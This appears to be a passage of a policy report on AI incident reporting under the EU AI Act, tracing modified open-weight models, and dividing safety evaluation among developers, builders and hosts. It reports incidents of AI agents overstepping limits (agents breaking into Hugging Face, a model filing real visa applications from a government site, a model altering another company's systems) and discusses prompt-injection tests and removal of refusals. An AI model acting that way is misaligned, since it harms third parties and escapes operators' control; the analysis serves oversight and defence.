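| Watching code sites, malware, forums and social media | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Yes, for public activity |
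| Support for outside research | Yes | Yes | With the customer's consent | Yes |
| Privacy-preserving logs and metadata | Yes | For the traffic | Only if the customer shares them | No |
| Records of broken use restrictions | Yes | Partly | From the customer | Only cases that become public |
| Checks on hidden reasoning | Yes | Yes | Only the customer can | Only the person running the model can |

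Outside research and community testing work best when anyone can download the model, because outsiders can then retrain it and examine its internal states. But this work measures what the model can do, not how often people use it for harm. Most of the other methods that still work after a download depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing to report it. A criminal group won't report its own misuse, and its victims may not know that it used an AI model.

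The Code requires a developer that supplies or uses its own AI systems to monitor the model as part of those systems. The developer has no matching duty to monitor the bank's assistant, although ignoring business customers altogether would hardly count as "appropriate" monitoring.

Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. The access duty doesn't apply to a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". A public download can count as access, but an evaluator may need expensive processors to run the model, and the Code doesn't specify who pays for them.

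### Why the records stay apart

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Many participants described the same split in information that the bank and its supplier face. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

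Even a company willing to share may not know where to send a report. Rao and colleagues found no central body that collects reports of faults, and existing incident databases each use their own criteria. Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Dramatic failures would then be more likely to be recorded than common ones, such as thousands of small errors in loan decisions. Some participants didn't know what they were supposed to do after detecting an anomaly.

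The NIST report covers more than systemic risk, and it collects opinions and published claims, so it can't show how common each obstacle is. But it makes clear that more logging would not solve the problem if the company with the logs can't share them or has nobody to send them to.

### Deadlines that start with awareness

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets specific deadlines for the initial report.

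| What the model's involvement led to | Days after the developer becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a copy of the weights leaving the developer's control | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

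Each deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

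Measure 9.1 of the Code requires a developer to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police reports, news, research and incident databases, and to tell modifiers, system builders and users how to report them. Recital (j) warns that information about an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time the developer hears of it, and calls for record-keeping beforehand. The Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which matters to developers who fear that a report will count against them in court. The Commission takes the same position in its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

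The Code's specific deadlines apply only to companies that follow it. Other developers, such as Meta, must follow the Act's general requirement to report without undue delay. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents, and regulators could learn from these reports about failures that a model's developer never sees. The European Commission had expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but it has been postponed along with the other high-risk rules.

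### One harm from a modified model

Suppose the developer in the running example publishes its model's weights in January. A hobbyist trains away the refusals and posts the result under a new name, without naming the original model. Someone else merges it with another company's model, and a third person compresses the merged version to run on cheaper hardware. A criminal group downloads the compressed model and connects it to a hacking scaffold on its own server. On 1 June, the group uses this system to break into a car-parts supplier and encrypt its files.

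| Who | What they know | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | The original model and the training that changed it | The original's name |
| Person who merges the models | The two files they combined | Where one of them came from |
| Person who compresses the result | The merged model's name | An exact match with the earlier weights |
| Criminal group | The prompts, tools and failed attempts | Almost everything, if it wipes the server |
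| Supplier | The damage and some network records | Whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack |
| Police | Whatever they recover from the server | The model's history, unless they can trace the file |
| Developer | The original model and its test results | Any sign that an incident occurred |

If the police seize the server in September, trace the model and tell the developer on 1 October, the initial report is due by 6 October. A developer that reports that day meets the five-day deadline, even though the attack happened 127 days earlier. If nobody traces the model, the reporting period never starts.

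The earlier example predicted 40 successful attacks a year from unfiltered downloads. Suppose victims recognise AI involvement in 30% of attacks, police recover the model in 20% of those cases, experts trace half of the recovered models, and someone tells the developer in 80% of the traced cases. These percentages are invented, but they show how quickly the losses multiply:

40 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = about 1 reported attack

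A developer that hears of one attack therefore can't conclude that there was only one. It also can't easily estimate the total, because nobody knows the percentages. Halving any one of them would halve the number of reports even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Tracing the file also doesn't show how much the developer's model contributed. Part of the merged model came from another company, and the group might have succeeded with a different model. The Code refers to indirect involvement, so the developer can report the incident before settling these questions. The root-cause analysis would still lack detail, because it should describe the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and the group may have deleted both. The hobbyist's small change falls far below the one-third threshold, so the hobbyist has no duty to report.

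With an API, the developer would have had an account name, payment details and perhaps the requests, depending on its data retention terms. It might have detected the attack before the supplier did.

### Incidents that fall outside the rules

The most prominent incident so far, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, was much easier to investigate because the agents came from OpenAI's own test environment and the victim was a technology company. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

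The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) is one likely source of such gaps. It covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code expressly adds serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a break-in the victim quickly contained caused none of the harms listed in the Act.

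OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. It filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, which was discovered later, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

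A report also doesn't guarantee a thorough investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient before it sent them formal questions.

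The US government has started to ask for more disclosure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model failed to load a practice form during testing, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned Emil Michael to design a reporting process. NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

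These efforts are aimed mainly at companies that can see what their own models do. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No API provider would see such a worm's requests. Victims and security firms would have to find it, and an independent channel could help them recognise that their separate cases had the same cause. That channel would still miss incidents that nobody identifies as involving AI.

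### Tracing open models

Hosting platforms offer the best starting point for finding models derived from a published one. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model they started from, and the site shows how often people download each model. Download counts measure interest better than use, because an automated system may download the same file every day and one download may serve a million customers. The counts also miss copies that people share elsewhere.

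When an uploader leaves out a model's origin, researchers can sometimes identify it from a fingerprint, a pattern in the model's weights or answers that links it to a known model. An unusual answer to a rare question can be a fingerprint. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes using fingerprints to fill in missing information about models.

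Even a fairly accurate fingerprint can produce many false matches. Suppose it recognises 95% of a model's descendants and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models. If 170,000 of 3 million models descend from Qwen, about 85% of the matches for Qwen would be correct. For a model with only 300 descendants, fewer than 1% of the matches would be correct. An investigator should therefore treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence, such as upload dates.

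Watermarks are signals that a developer deliberately adds, usually to a model's outputs. They could link a phishing email to a model even if police never found the server. But Rao and colleagues cite research warning that hostile users can easily remove watermarks from AI-generated text. If separate software adds the watermark, anyone running the weights can leave that software out. A signature inside the weights might last longer, but it would have to survive retraining, merging and compression.

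### Whether use restrictions survive

Some developers forbid harmful uses in their licences, but the ban stays visible only if everyone who modifies the model repeats the terms. Someone who builds a system from a modified version may therefore never learn of it. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the terms are lost this way.

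In October 2025, researchers collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. They extracted 1,033,781 links between models and the models derived from them, using tags, model descriptions and repository names. They then searched licence texts for restrictions on harmful use and found 1,916 original models with such terms. These models had 133,812 descendants within ten rounds of modification, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression.

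Visible evidence of the restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, the share of descendants that still showed them fell by about 41% at each step:

remaining share = 0.5^(steps / 1.31)

After four steps, about 12% would remain. Major families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen all showed substantial losses.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether someone could work out from public information which restrictions applied to a model. They counted a case as undecidable if the model had no recognisable licence, if an ancestor's licence was missing, or if a merged model's parents had conflicting terms and there was too little evidence to settle the conflict. The share of decidable cases fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon", the point at which at least 80% of descendants are undecidable.

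Only 38% of descendants were decidable after one step, although the share sometimes exceeded 50% over the next three steps. If more than 40% had to be decidable, the horizon would be one step. Most of the loss of decidability comes from missing information. Active relicensing was much rarer, even among merged models with at least one restricted parent. Modifiers switched to a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases where the parents' terms conflicted and 4.5% of cases where all the parents were restricted.

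Xu and colleagues compared this with software packages on PyPI, a repository for Python. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to keep its terms, and scored how restrictive the licences of dependent packages were. The average score fell from 1 to 0.42 after two steps of dependency, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. PyPI records dependencies in a machine-readable form, which may explain the difference. But the comparison is loose, since depending on a package isn't the same as modifying a model, and the two scores measure different things.

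The methods were reasonably accurate. Compared with an AI judge's reading of 417 repositories, the extraction identified parent models with 94% precision and recall, but it recognised only 69% of the models that had no parent. The licence classifier found 91% of the restrictive texts in a human-checked sample of 200. However, the study covers one platform at one time, and a restriction can remain legally binding after its text disappears from a model's page.

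Xu and colleagues also simulated three ways for a platform to fill in missing licences. In the first, a model inherited the strictest terms among its ancestors. In the second, it inherited terms only if its ancestors agreed. These two designs gave nearly identical results, so the table shows only the first. The third, mandatory declaration, required every model covered to carry its ancestors' terms, or "restrictive" terms if its ancestors had none.

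| Share of unlabelled models covered | Average horizon with strictest inheritance | Average horizon with mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 steps | 7.3 steps |
| 50% | 7.0 steps | 8.5 steps |
| 75% | 8.5 steps | 19.8 steps |
| 100% | More than 30 steps | More than 30 steps |

Label inheritance does little at first because many unlabelled models have no labelled ancestor. Mandatory declaration works sooner, partly because the simulation assigns those models a default answer. That answer could be wrong, so the longer horizon measures how many models have a label, whether or not it is correct.

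Better labels would help only where a developer has set a restriction to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 open models use permissive licences, while 17.8% have custom licences with use policies. Standard open-source licences can't forbid particular fields of use. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a developer's ban on a use such as surveillance will reach the companies that build on modified versions of its model.

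### Responding to a problem

Once a developer confirms a problem with a hosted model, it can use the controls described earlier, such as filters, rollbacks and suspensions, and then check new traffic to see whether the change worked. When a customer runs a private copy, the developer depends on that customer to install a fix and report the result.

The developer of an open-weight model can stop downloads, publish a safer version, ask other sites to remove copies and dangerous variants, and ask hosting firms to filter the model or stop offering it. For copies on private machines, the developer can only help protect the people and systems that those copies could harm, for example by sending details of an attack to security firms and the maintainers of vulnerable software.

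In the worked example, 100 attempts with unfiltered downloads produced 40 successful attacks. Suppose they all relied on one software flaw, and a fix cuts the success rate from 0.4 to 0.1 for those who install it. If three-quarters of the targets do so, the expected number falls to:

100 × (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 17.5

The fix more than halves the harm without changing the model, but it works only for that flaw. No comparable update exists to improve most people's ability to recognise a convincing fraud, and defences against a biological threat could take far longer to put in place than a software fix.

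If the developer in the running example finds a serious problem during its six months of API sales, it can still cancel the public release. It should therefore decide before the API launch which findings would make it cancel, and spend part of those months looking for them. After publication, the same findings can influence its next release, because Measure 2.1 requires developers to consider monitoring results, serious incidents and near misses involving similar models when they identify a new model's risks.

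## Dividing evaluation between developers, system builders and hosts

When a coding agent wipes a client's database, more than one company could have prevented it. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the system builder could have required approval for deletions, and the firm running the servers might have noticed the unusual commands. Most proposals for deciding who should have checked in advance use one of three principles: control, foreseeable risk or lowest cost.

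### Control, foreseeable risk and lowest cost

Buytaert (2026) argues in *Responsibility follows control* that responsibility should fall on the people who decide what a model can access and whether it can act without approval, because those decisions determine whether harm is possible. Several parties may share this responsibility. Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for running websites. The owner of a fraudulent Drupal site is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reported security flaws.

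MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, puts more of the duty on the developer. MacCarthy argues that ordinary use of a capable model poses foreseeable risks. Publishing the weights is a separate business decision that doesn't remove those risks, so the developer should have to reduce them to an acceptable level whether or not it publishes. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which MacCarthy considers no reason to test it less.

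The least-cost principle comes from the economics of accident law. *AI and the law* (2024) explains that if liability falls on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, society gets its precautions at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when several companies can each reduce the harm, any company that faces no loss under the rules will probably spend too little on prevention.

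| Case | Control | Foreseeable risk | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent system builder | Builder | Developer tests for likely carelessness and warns builders | Usually the builder |
| Flaw in the base model | Developer | Developer | Developer, if many builders use the model |
| Malicious modifier | Modifier, and the developer for its decision to release | Developer | Developer before release; nobody afterwards |

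The negligent builder is the easiest case. A builder that lets an agent run any command on a client's database controls the agent's permissions and could easily add an approval step. Under MacCarthy's principle, the developer would still have to measure how often its model issues destructive commands, because it can foresee that some builders will set permissions carelessly.

Suppose the model tends to obey instructions hidden in documents it reads. The developer controls the training and can foresee the problem. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), recording the builder as the owner of the system doesn't by itself make the builder responsible for parts it can't control. Whether it costs less for the developer to repair the model or for each builder to work around the problem depends on the number of builders. If a repair costs the developer €2 million and a workaround costs each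 builder €20,000 (both figures invented), the repair is cheaper once more than 100 builders use the model. But with open weights, the repair helps only those who install the new version.

The principles differ most when someone downloads a model, trains away its refusals and sells the result to fraudsters. Under the control principle, the modifier is correctly held responsible, but nobody may be able to find them. Buytaert accepts that publication can be the last time anyone has meaningful control over a model. He would let governments block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Fraud does not meet that threshold, and in July 2026 he knew of no public evidence that any open-weight model had met it.

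MacCarthy would require the developer to act earlier and would ban models that fail their assessment. He replies to the objection that users can remove the safeguards by arguing that people can also remove them from closed models, through distillation (training another model on the first one's answers) or fine-tuning. That is a good reason to build safeguards into open models but not to rely on them, since the host of a closed model can detect some attempts to remove safeguards and close the user's account.

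The two positions conflict less over evaluation than over bans, because Buytaert also wants developers to have obligations for testing and release decisions. A law could require an assessment before every open release of a capable model and reserve bans for extreme cases.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when someone strips the safeguards from a model they reach through an API, some liability should shift from the developer to the deployer or user. This is reasonable if the customer hid the change from a developer that was checking for it. But people predictably remove refusals from open-weight models, and reducing the developer's liability in that case would give it less reason to run tampering tests.

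The least-cost principle works less well for small companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which concerns start-ups that sell AI legal services, explains that firms disregard any liability beyond what they own. Suppose a start-up with €1 million in assets has a 10% chance of causing €50 million in damage. The expected harm is €5 million, but the start-up expects to lose only €100,000. It would therefore refuse to spend €500,000 on a test that would remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive to test if insurers charged less for well-tested products.

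Buytaert thinks it is harder to decide what governments should require before any harm occurs than who should answer for it afterwards. One reason is that evaluation requires both knowledge and control, and developers and deployers each have only part of what is needed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. If developers and deployers divide the work, they therefore also need to pass on their results.

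### A divided evaluation, step by step

Several proposals fit together into one procedure:

1. The developer tests the model's capabilities in reference systems and publishes the conditions it assumed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers receive a description of the system and surroundings the developer had in mind.
2. The developer sets operating limits and leaves a margin for changes it expects others to make. Williams and colleagues call this margin a "buffer" and suggest that the developer specify when a modification is likely to exceed it.
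3. The builder checks whether its system stays within those limits. If it does, the builder can rely on the developer's results.
4. The builder tests what its own tools, data, instructions and users change.
5. The company that hosts the model watches for misuse, as far as its contracts and the law allow.
6. Builders and hosts report incidents to the developer, which repeats the affected tests and revises the limits.

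A builder can legitimately leave the model out of its own assessment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of RobotCorp, a company with a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp's safety case covers the agent as RobotCorp has configured it and lists the base agent among the things RobotCorp relies on but doesn't vouch for. This saves RobotCorp from repeating Google's work, but the safety case's conclusion is only as reliable as Google's evidence.

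Pinacho-Davidson proposes a way to connect the model tests to the product tests. The first part is a black-box test, in which the tester uses automated tools such as Garak to try to provoke harmful answers without access to the model's internals. The tester then scores the severity of each failure, using a method adapted from the way security teams score software flaws. A harmful answer to an ordinary question counts as more severe than one that requires an elaborate jailbreak.

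The second part is a grey-box test of the application, in which the tester can't see inside the model but knows the organisation's rules, users and data. If the application looks up documents, the tester can check whether it finds the right ones and whether its answers agree with them. Every relevant answer also comes with a digitally signed report of the sources and components behind it, so an auditor can later tell whether anyone has altered the report.

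Pinacho-Davidson reports no trial of the combined method. The severity score suits accidents, because ordinary customers seldom attempt jailbreaks, but it would understate the danger from criminals, who need only one successful jailbreak. A signed report can prove that a record is unaltered, but not that the answer in it was right. The combination is still useful for a bank that buys a model through an API, because the bank can do both parts without the developer's help.

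### A bank's refund agent

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples wants an agent that pays refunds of up to €50 without a person's approval. The figures here are invented. The developer tested the model by planting hidden instructions in 1,000 documents, and the model obeyed 5% of them. But the developer's published limits assume that a person approves every payment, so the bank can't rely on this result.

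The bank therefore builds a test version with fake accounts and plants instructions in 500 payment references, the short notes that customers attach to transfers. The agent pays 40 wrong refunds, a rate of 8%. The bank then changes its refund software to pay only if the ledger shows a duplicate charge, and wrong refunds fall to 2, or 0.4%. With so few failures, the true rate could still be above 1%. If fraudsters make 10,000 such attempts a year, then at the measured rates the agent would pay 800 wrong refunds without the check, costing at most €40,000, and 40 with it, costing at most €2,000.

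After launch, the developer's classifiers detect the same hidden text arriving from six banks, a pattern that no single bank could see. One of the banks sends the developer an example with the personal details removed, and the developer adds it to its tests and warns its other customers.

This arrangement covers the risk fairly well, but it depends on the companies having some relationship. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two situations where they may have none. A bank that gets its model through a cloud platform has a contract with the cloud company but perhaps none with the developer, so it may have nobody to ask about the 5%. An agent may also choose an outside search service during a task. The search company may never learn that its results influenced a payment, and the bank would struggle to get a written agreement from it.

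EU law would help more if the bank used the agent for loan decisions. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if they find this duty uncertain or excessive. The Commission announced that it would issue guidelines on value-chain responsibilities in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

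The bank's tests also don't cover the risk that many banks fail at once because they share a model, so a regulator would have to look for it.

### A published model on rented servers

Suppose an IT-support firm downloads a model that a stranger fine-tuned from the weights published by the developer in the running example. The firm connects the model to its clients' servers and pays a hosting company to run it.

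The developer's tampering tests give the firm a worst-case estimate of what such a variant can do, provided the firm knows which model the variant descends from. The stranger did no testing, and the EU's one-third rule didn't require any. The download site can display the model's declared origin and scan the file for malicious code. The firm runs the developer's refusal check and then tests the agent on copies of its clients' servers. The agent deletes backups in 3 of 200 invented trial jobs, so the firm requires approval for every deletion. The hosting company can watch the traffic for signs of an attack.

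Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, from the duty to make written agreements. If the firm built a high-risk system on an open-weight model, it would therefore need a written agreement with the model's developer, even though anyone can download the model without asking. The Act sets out no procedure for making these agreements when a model has thousands of downloaders.

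The remaining gaps are much larger if a criminal group downloads the same file and runs it on its own machines.

| Task | Bank's refund agent | IT-support firm | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's capabilities | Developer | Developer, before publication | Developer, before publication |
| Test the tools and permissions | Bank | IT-support firm | Nobody who would share the results |
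| Watch for misuse | Developer, as host | Hosting company | Nobody |
| Report incidents | Bank | Firm, if it can trace the original developer | Victims, if they recognise that AI was involved |
| Repair the model | Developer | Firm, if it installs a new version | Nobody |

For the criminal group, the developer's work before publication is the only part of the division of labour that remains. Assigning more duties to builders and hosts would therefore improve the first two columns but do little for the third.

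### Governing systems, companies and cloud hosts

Goemans and colleagues describe how oversight beyond model testing could work for systems, companies and cloud hosts.

System governance would apply to builders whose products are much more capable than the underlying model, such as a coding assistant with an unusually good scaffold. These builders would run dangerous-capability tests and add safeguards, as developers do now, while makers of language-learning apps would have no such duties. Goemans and colleagues admit that it would be hard to identify these builders among so many. A regulator could start with products for coding, cybersecurity and AI research, and compare their scores with those of the developer's reference systems. If a product scored no higher, the developer's evaluation would probably cover it.

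Company governance covers an organisation's decision-making, such as its reporting channels, safety committees and required reviews before it lets a model reason for longer. Stricter versions would require some companies to register or get permission to operate. Governance at the company level could catch risks that arise from several products together, but it has little effect on open-weight models that many unconnected people develop and change. Goemans and colleagues also warn that licensing could favour established companies and that internal rules can turn into box-ticking.

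Cloud governance relies on the companies that own the servers. They can check who a customer is, look for dangerous content, or notice unusual amounts of computing. Goemans and colleagues think these signals work best in combination. Suppose 10 of a cloud company's 100,000 customers are attackers:

| Signal (invented figures) | Attackers flagged | Other customers flagged | Share of flagged customers who are attackers |
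|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Unusual computing | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Both | about 7 | 20 | about 26% |

The last row depends on the two signals being independent. But security firms would often trigger both, so the cloud company would also need to know which customers have a legitimate reason. Privacy laws, confidentiality clauses and customers who encrypt everything might still hinder its monitoring. Attackers may also use no more computing than ordinary customers. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody has yet studied in depth whether such monitoring is feasible.

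MacCarthy would use the same companies to enforce a ban. A US order could require Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop distributing or running a model that had failed its assessment. Ordinary businesses would then avoid the model. But people could still run the copies they already had, and the order wouldn't reach foreign hosts without international cooperation. MacCarthy wants the United States to seek that cooperation with China.

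### Guidance for the whole value chain

The non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop in April 2024 on dividing responsibilities for open models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists the resulting 15 measures and names the main actors for each. Ten of the measures aim to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond.

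The guidance shows how several actors could help reduce one harm, intimate images made without the subject's consent. The developer screens the training data, and companies that adapt the model add filters. The hosting site removes models tailored to produce such images. App makers add detection and a way for users to report problems, and social media platforms limit the spread of the images.

It also distinguishes hosts that run a model, and can monitor its use, from sites that only offer downloads. A download site can suspend the person who uploaded a dangerous model or make the model harder to find, but it has little control over the people who download it.

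Developers are a main actor for 12 of the 15 measures, and hosting services for 5. Companies and individuals that adapt models ("adapters") are a main actor for only one, safeguards for their own use. This division made sense when few people knew how adapters worked, but it leaves developers responsible for a lot after they have lost control of the model. Partnership on AI suggested that adapters might deserve closer attention as that part of the industry matured.

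The guidance distinguishes reckless use from deliberate misuse. This matters for evaluation because better documentation can stop the IT-support firm from giving its agent dangerous permissions, but a criminal group will ignore it or use it to choose a model.

### Objections to dividing the work

There may be too many builders to supervise. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, according to figures that Williams and colleagues cite. But most builders would stay within the developer's limits, and only those that exceeded them would need a full evaluation. If 1% of 18,000 builders did so, there would be 180 to evaluate.

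Even that number might be more than the available experts could handle. If each evaluation took four specialists a month, the 180 would take 60 specialists a year. Williams and colleagues worry that a wider duty to produce safety cases would lower the quality of those cases, because qualified authors would be scarce and regulators would have less time to read each one. A developer could save much of this effort by giving builders ready-made tests, though each company would still have to adapt them.

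Dividing the work also risks paying for the same test many times. If the 180 builders each spent €100,000 repeating the developer's capability tests, they would spend €18 million in total on results the developer already had. Some repetition is worthwhile, because a developer has an incentive to find few problems. A few independent evaluators could check the developer's results more cheaply, and builders could spend their money on testing what they had changed.

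The privacy objection, that strict duties could lead developers to store customers' conversations, is harder to answer. Companies can reduce the problem by sharing test cases instead of conversations, as the bank did with its hidden instruction. That works for known failures, but finding a new kind of misuse may require someone to read real conversations.

The most serious objection is that each party may assume another is responsible. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the boundaries between roles are often blurry for general-purpose AI, which makes oversight more expensive. A company could also exploit these boundaries. Williams and colleagues point out that if only the original developer had to avoid certain training data, it could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data.

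In many countries, existing laws don't make anyone responsible for testing what an underlying model can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 43 provisions that fall on deployers and 40 that fall on providers, and found that evaluation duties generally depend on how a system is used rather than on the underlying model's capabilities. Government testing doesn't fill this gap, because AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't require a developer to change one.

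*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a table that sets out each party's responsibilities at every stage of a system's life. The bank and its supplier could attach one to their contract and find out before launch if, for example, neither had planned to test the agent again after a model update. A law could require the company that sells the finished product to run any test the contract doesn't assign.

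Courts face a similar problem after harm occurs, because victims can seldom prove how much each company contributed. In certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from US pollution law, under which each contributor is liable for its share of the clean-up unless it proves otherwise. That would give every company a reason to keep records of its tests, but it wouldn't help against an anonymous modifier with no assets.

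### Resilience against risks nobody controls

Goemans and colleagues propose societal resilience (the ability to withstand harm and recover from it) as a complement to oversight, because no oversight can eliminate the risk and some forms may take years to work. When a criminal group runs a model on its own machines, resilience is almost the only thing anyone can still improve.

Resilience measures work without anyone knowing which model an attacker used. In the earlier worked example, unfiltered downloads led to 40 successful attacks a year. If each cost its victim €1 million, the annual damage would be €40 million. If better backups and rehearsed recovery plans cut the average loss to €300,000, the damage would fall to €12 million, even with the same model and number of attacks. The backups would also help after an ordinary hardware failure.

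For biological threats, Goemans and colleagues point to companies that make DNA to order. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen their orders carefully. An attacker with a capable model still needs physical materials, so screening can stop a plan that the model's developer never hears of. But a rule for funded researchers affects attackers only indirectly, by rewarding suppliers that screen every customer, and a supplier that doesn't screen could keep selling to other customers.

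Governments may also have to prepare for models from other countries. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* recommends that Europe build safety infrastructure, governance standards and defences against the misuse of powerful models it doesn't control. Europe can help its hospitals and power companies withstand an attack even though it can't stop a foreign developer from releasing a model's weights.

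Resilience, too, can become a duty that no one takes on, because each company gains only part of the benefit from making society safer. Relying on resilience also moves costs from the developer that publishes a model to the taxpayers and potential victims who prepare for its misuse. Governments could recover some of these costs through a levy on developers of the most capable models, though they would struggle to collect it from developers abroad.
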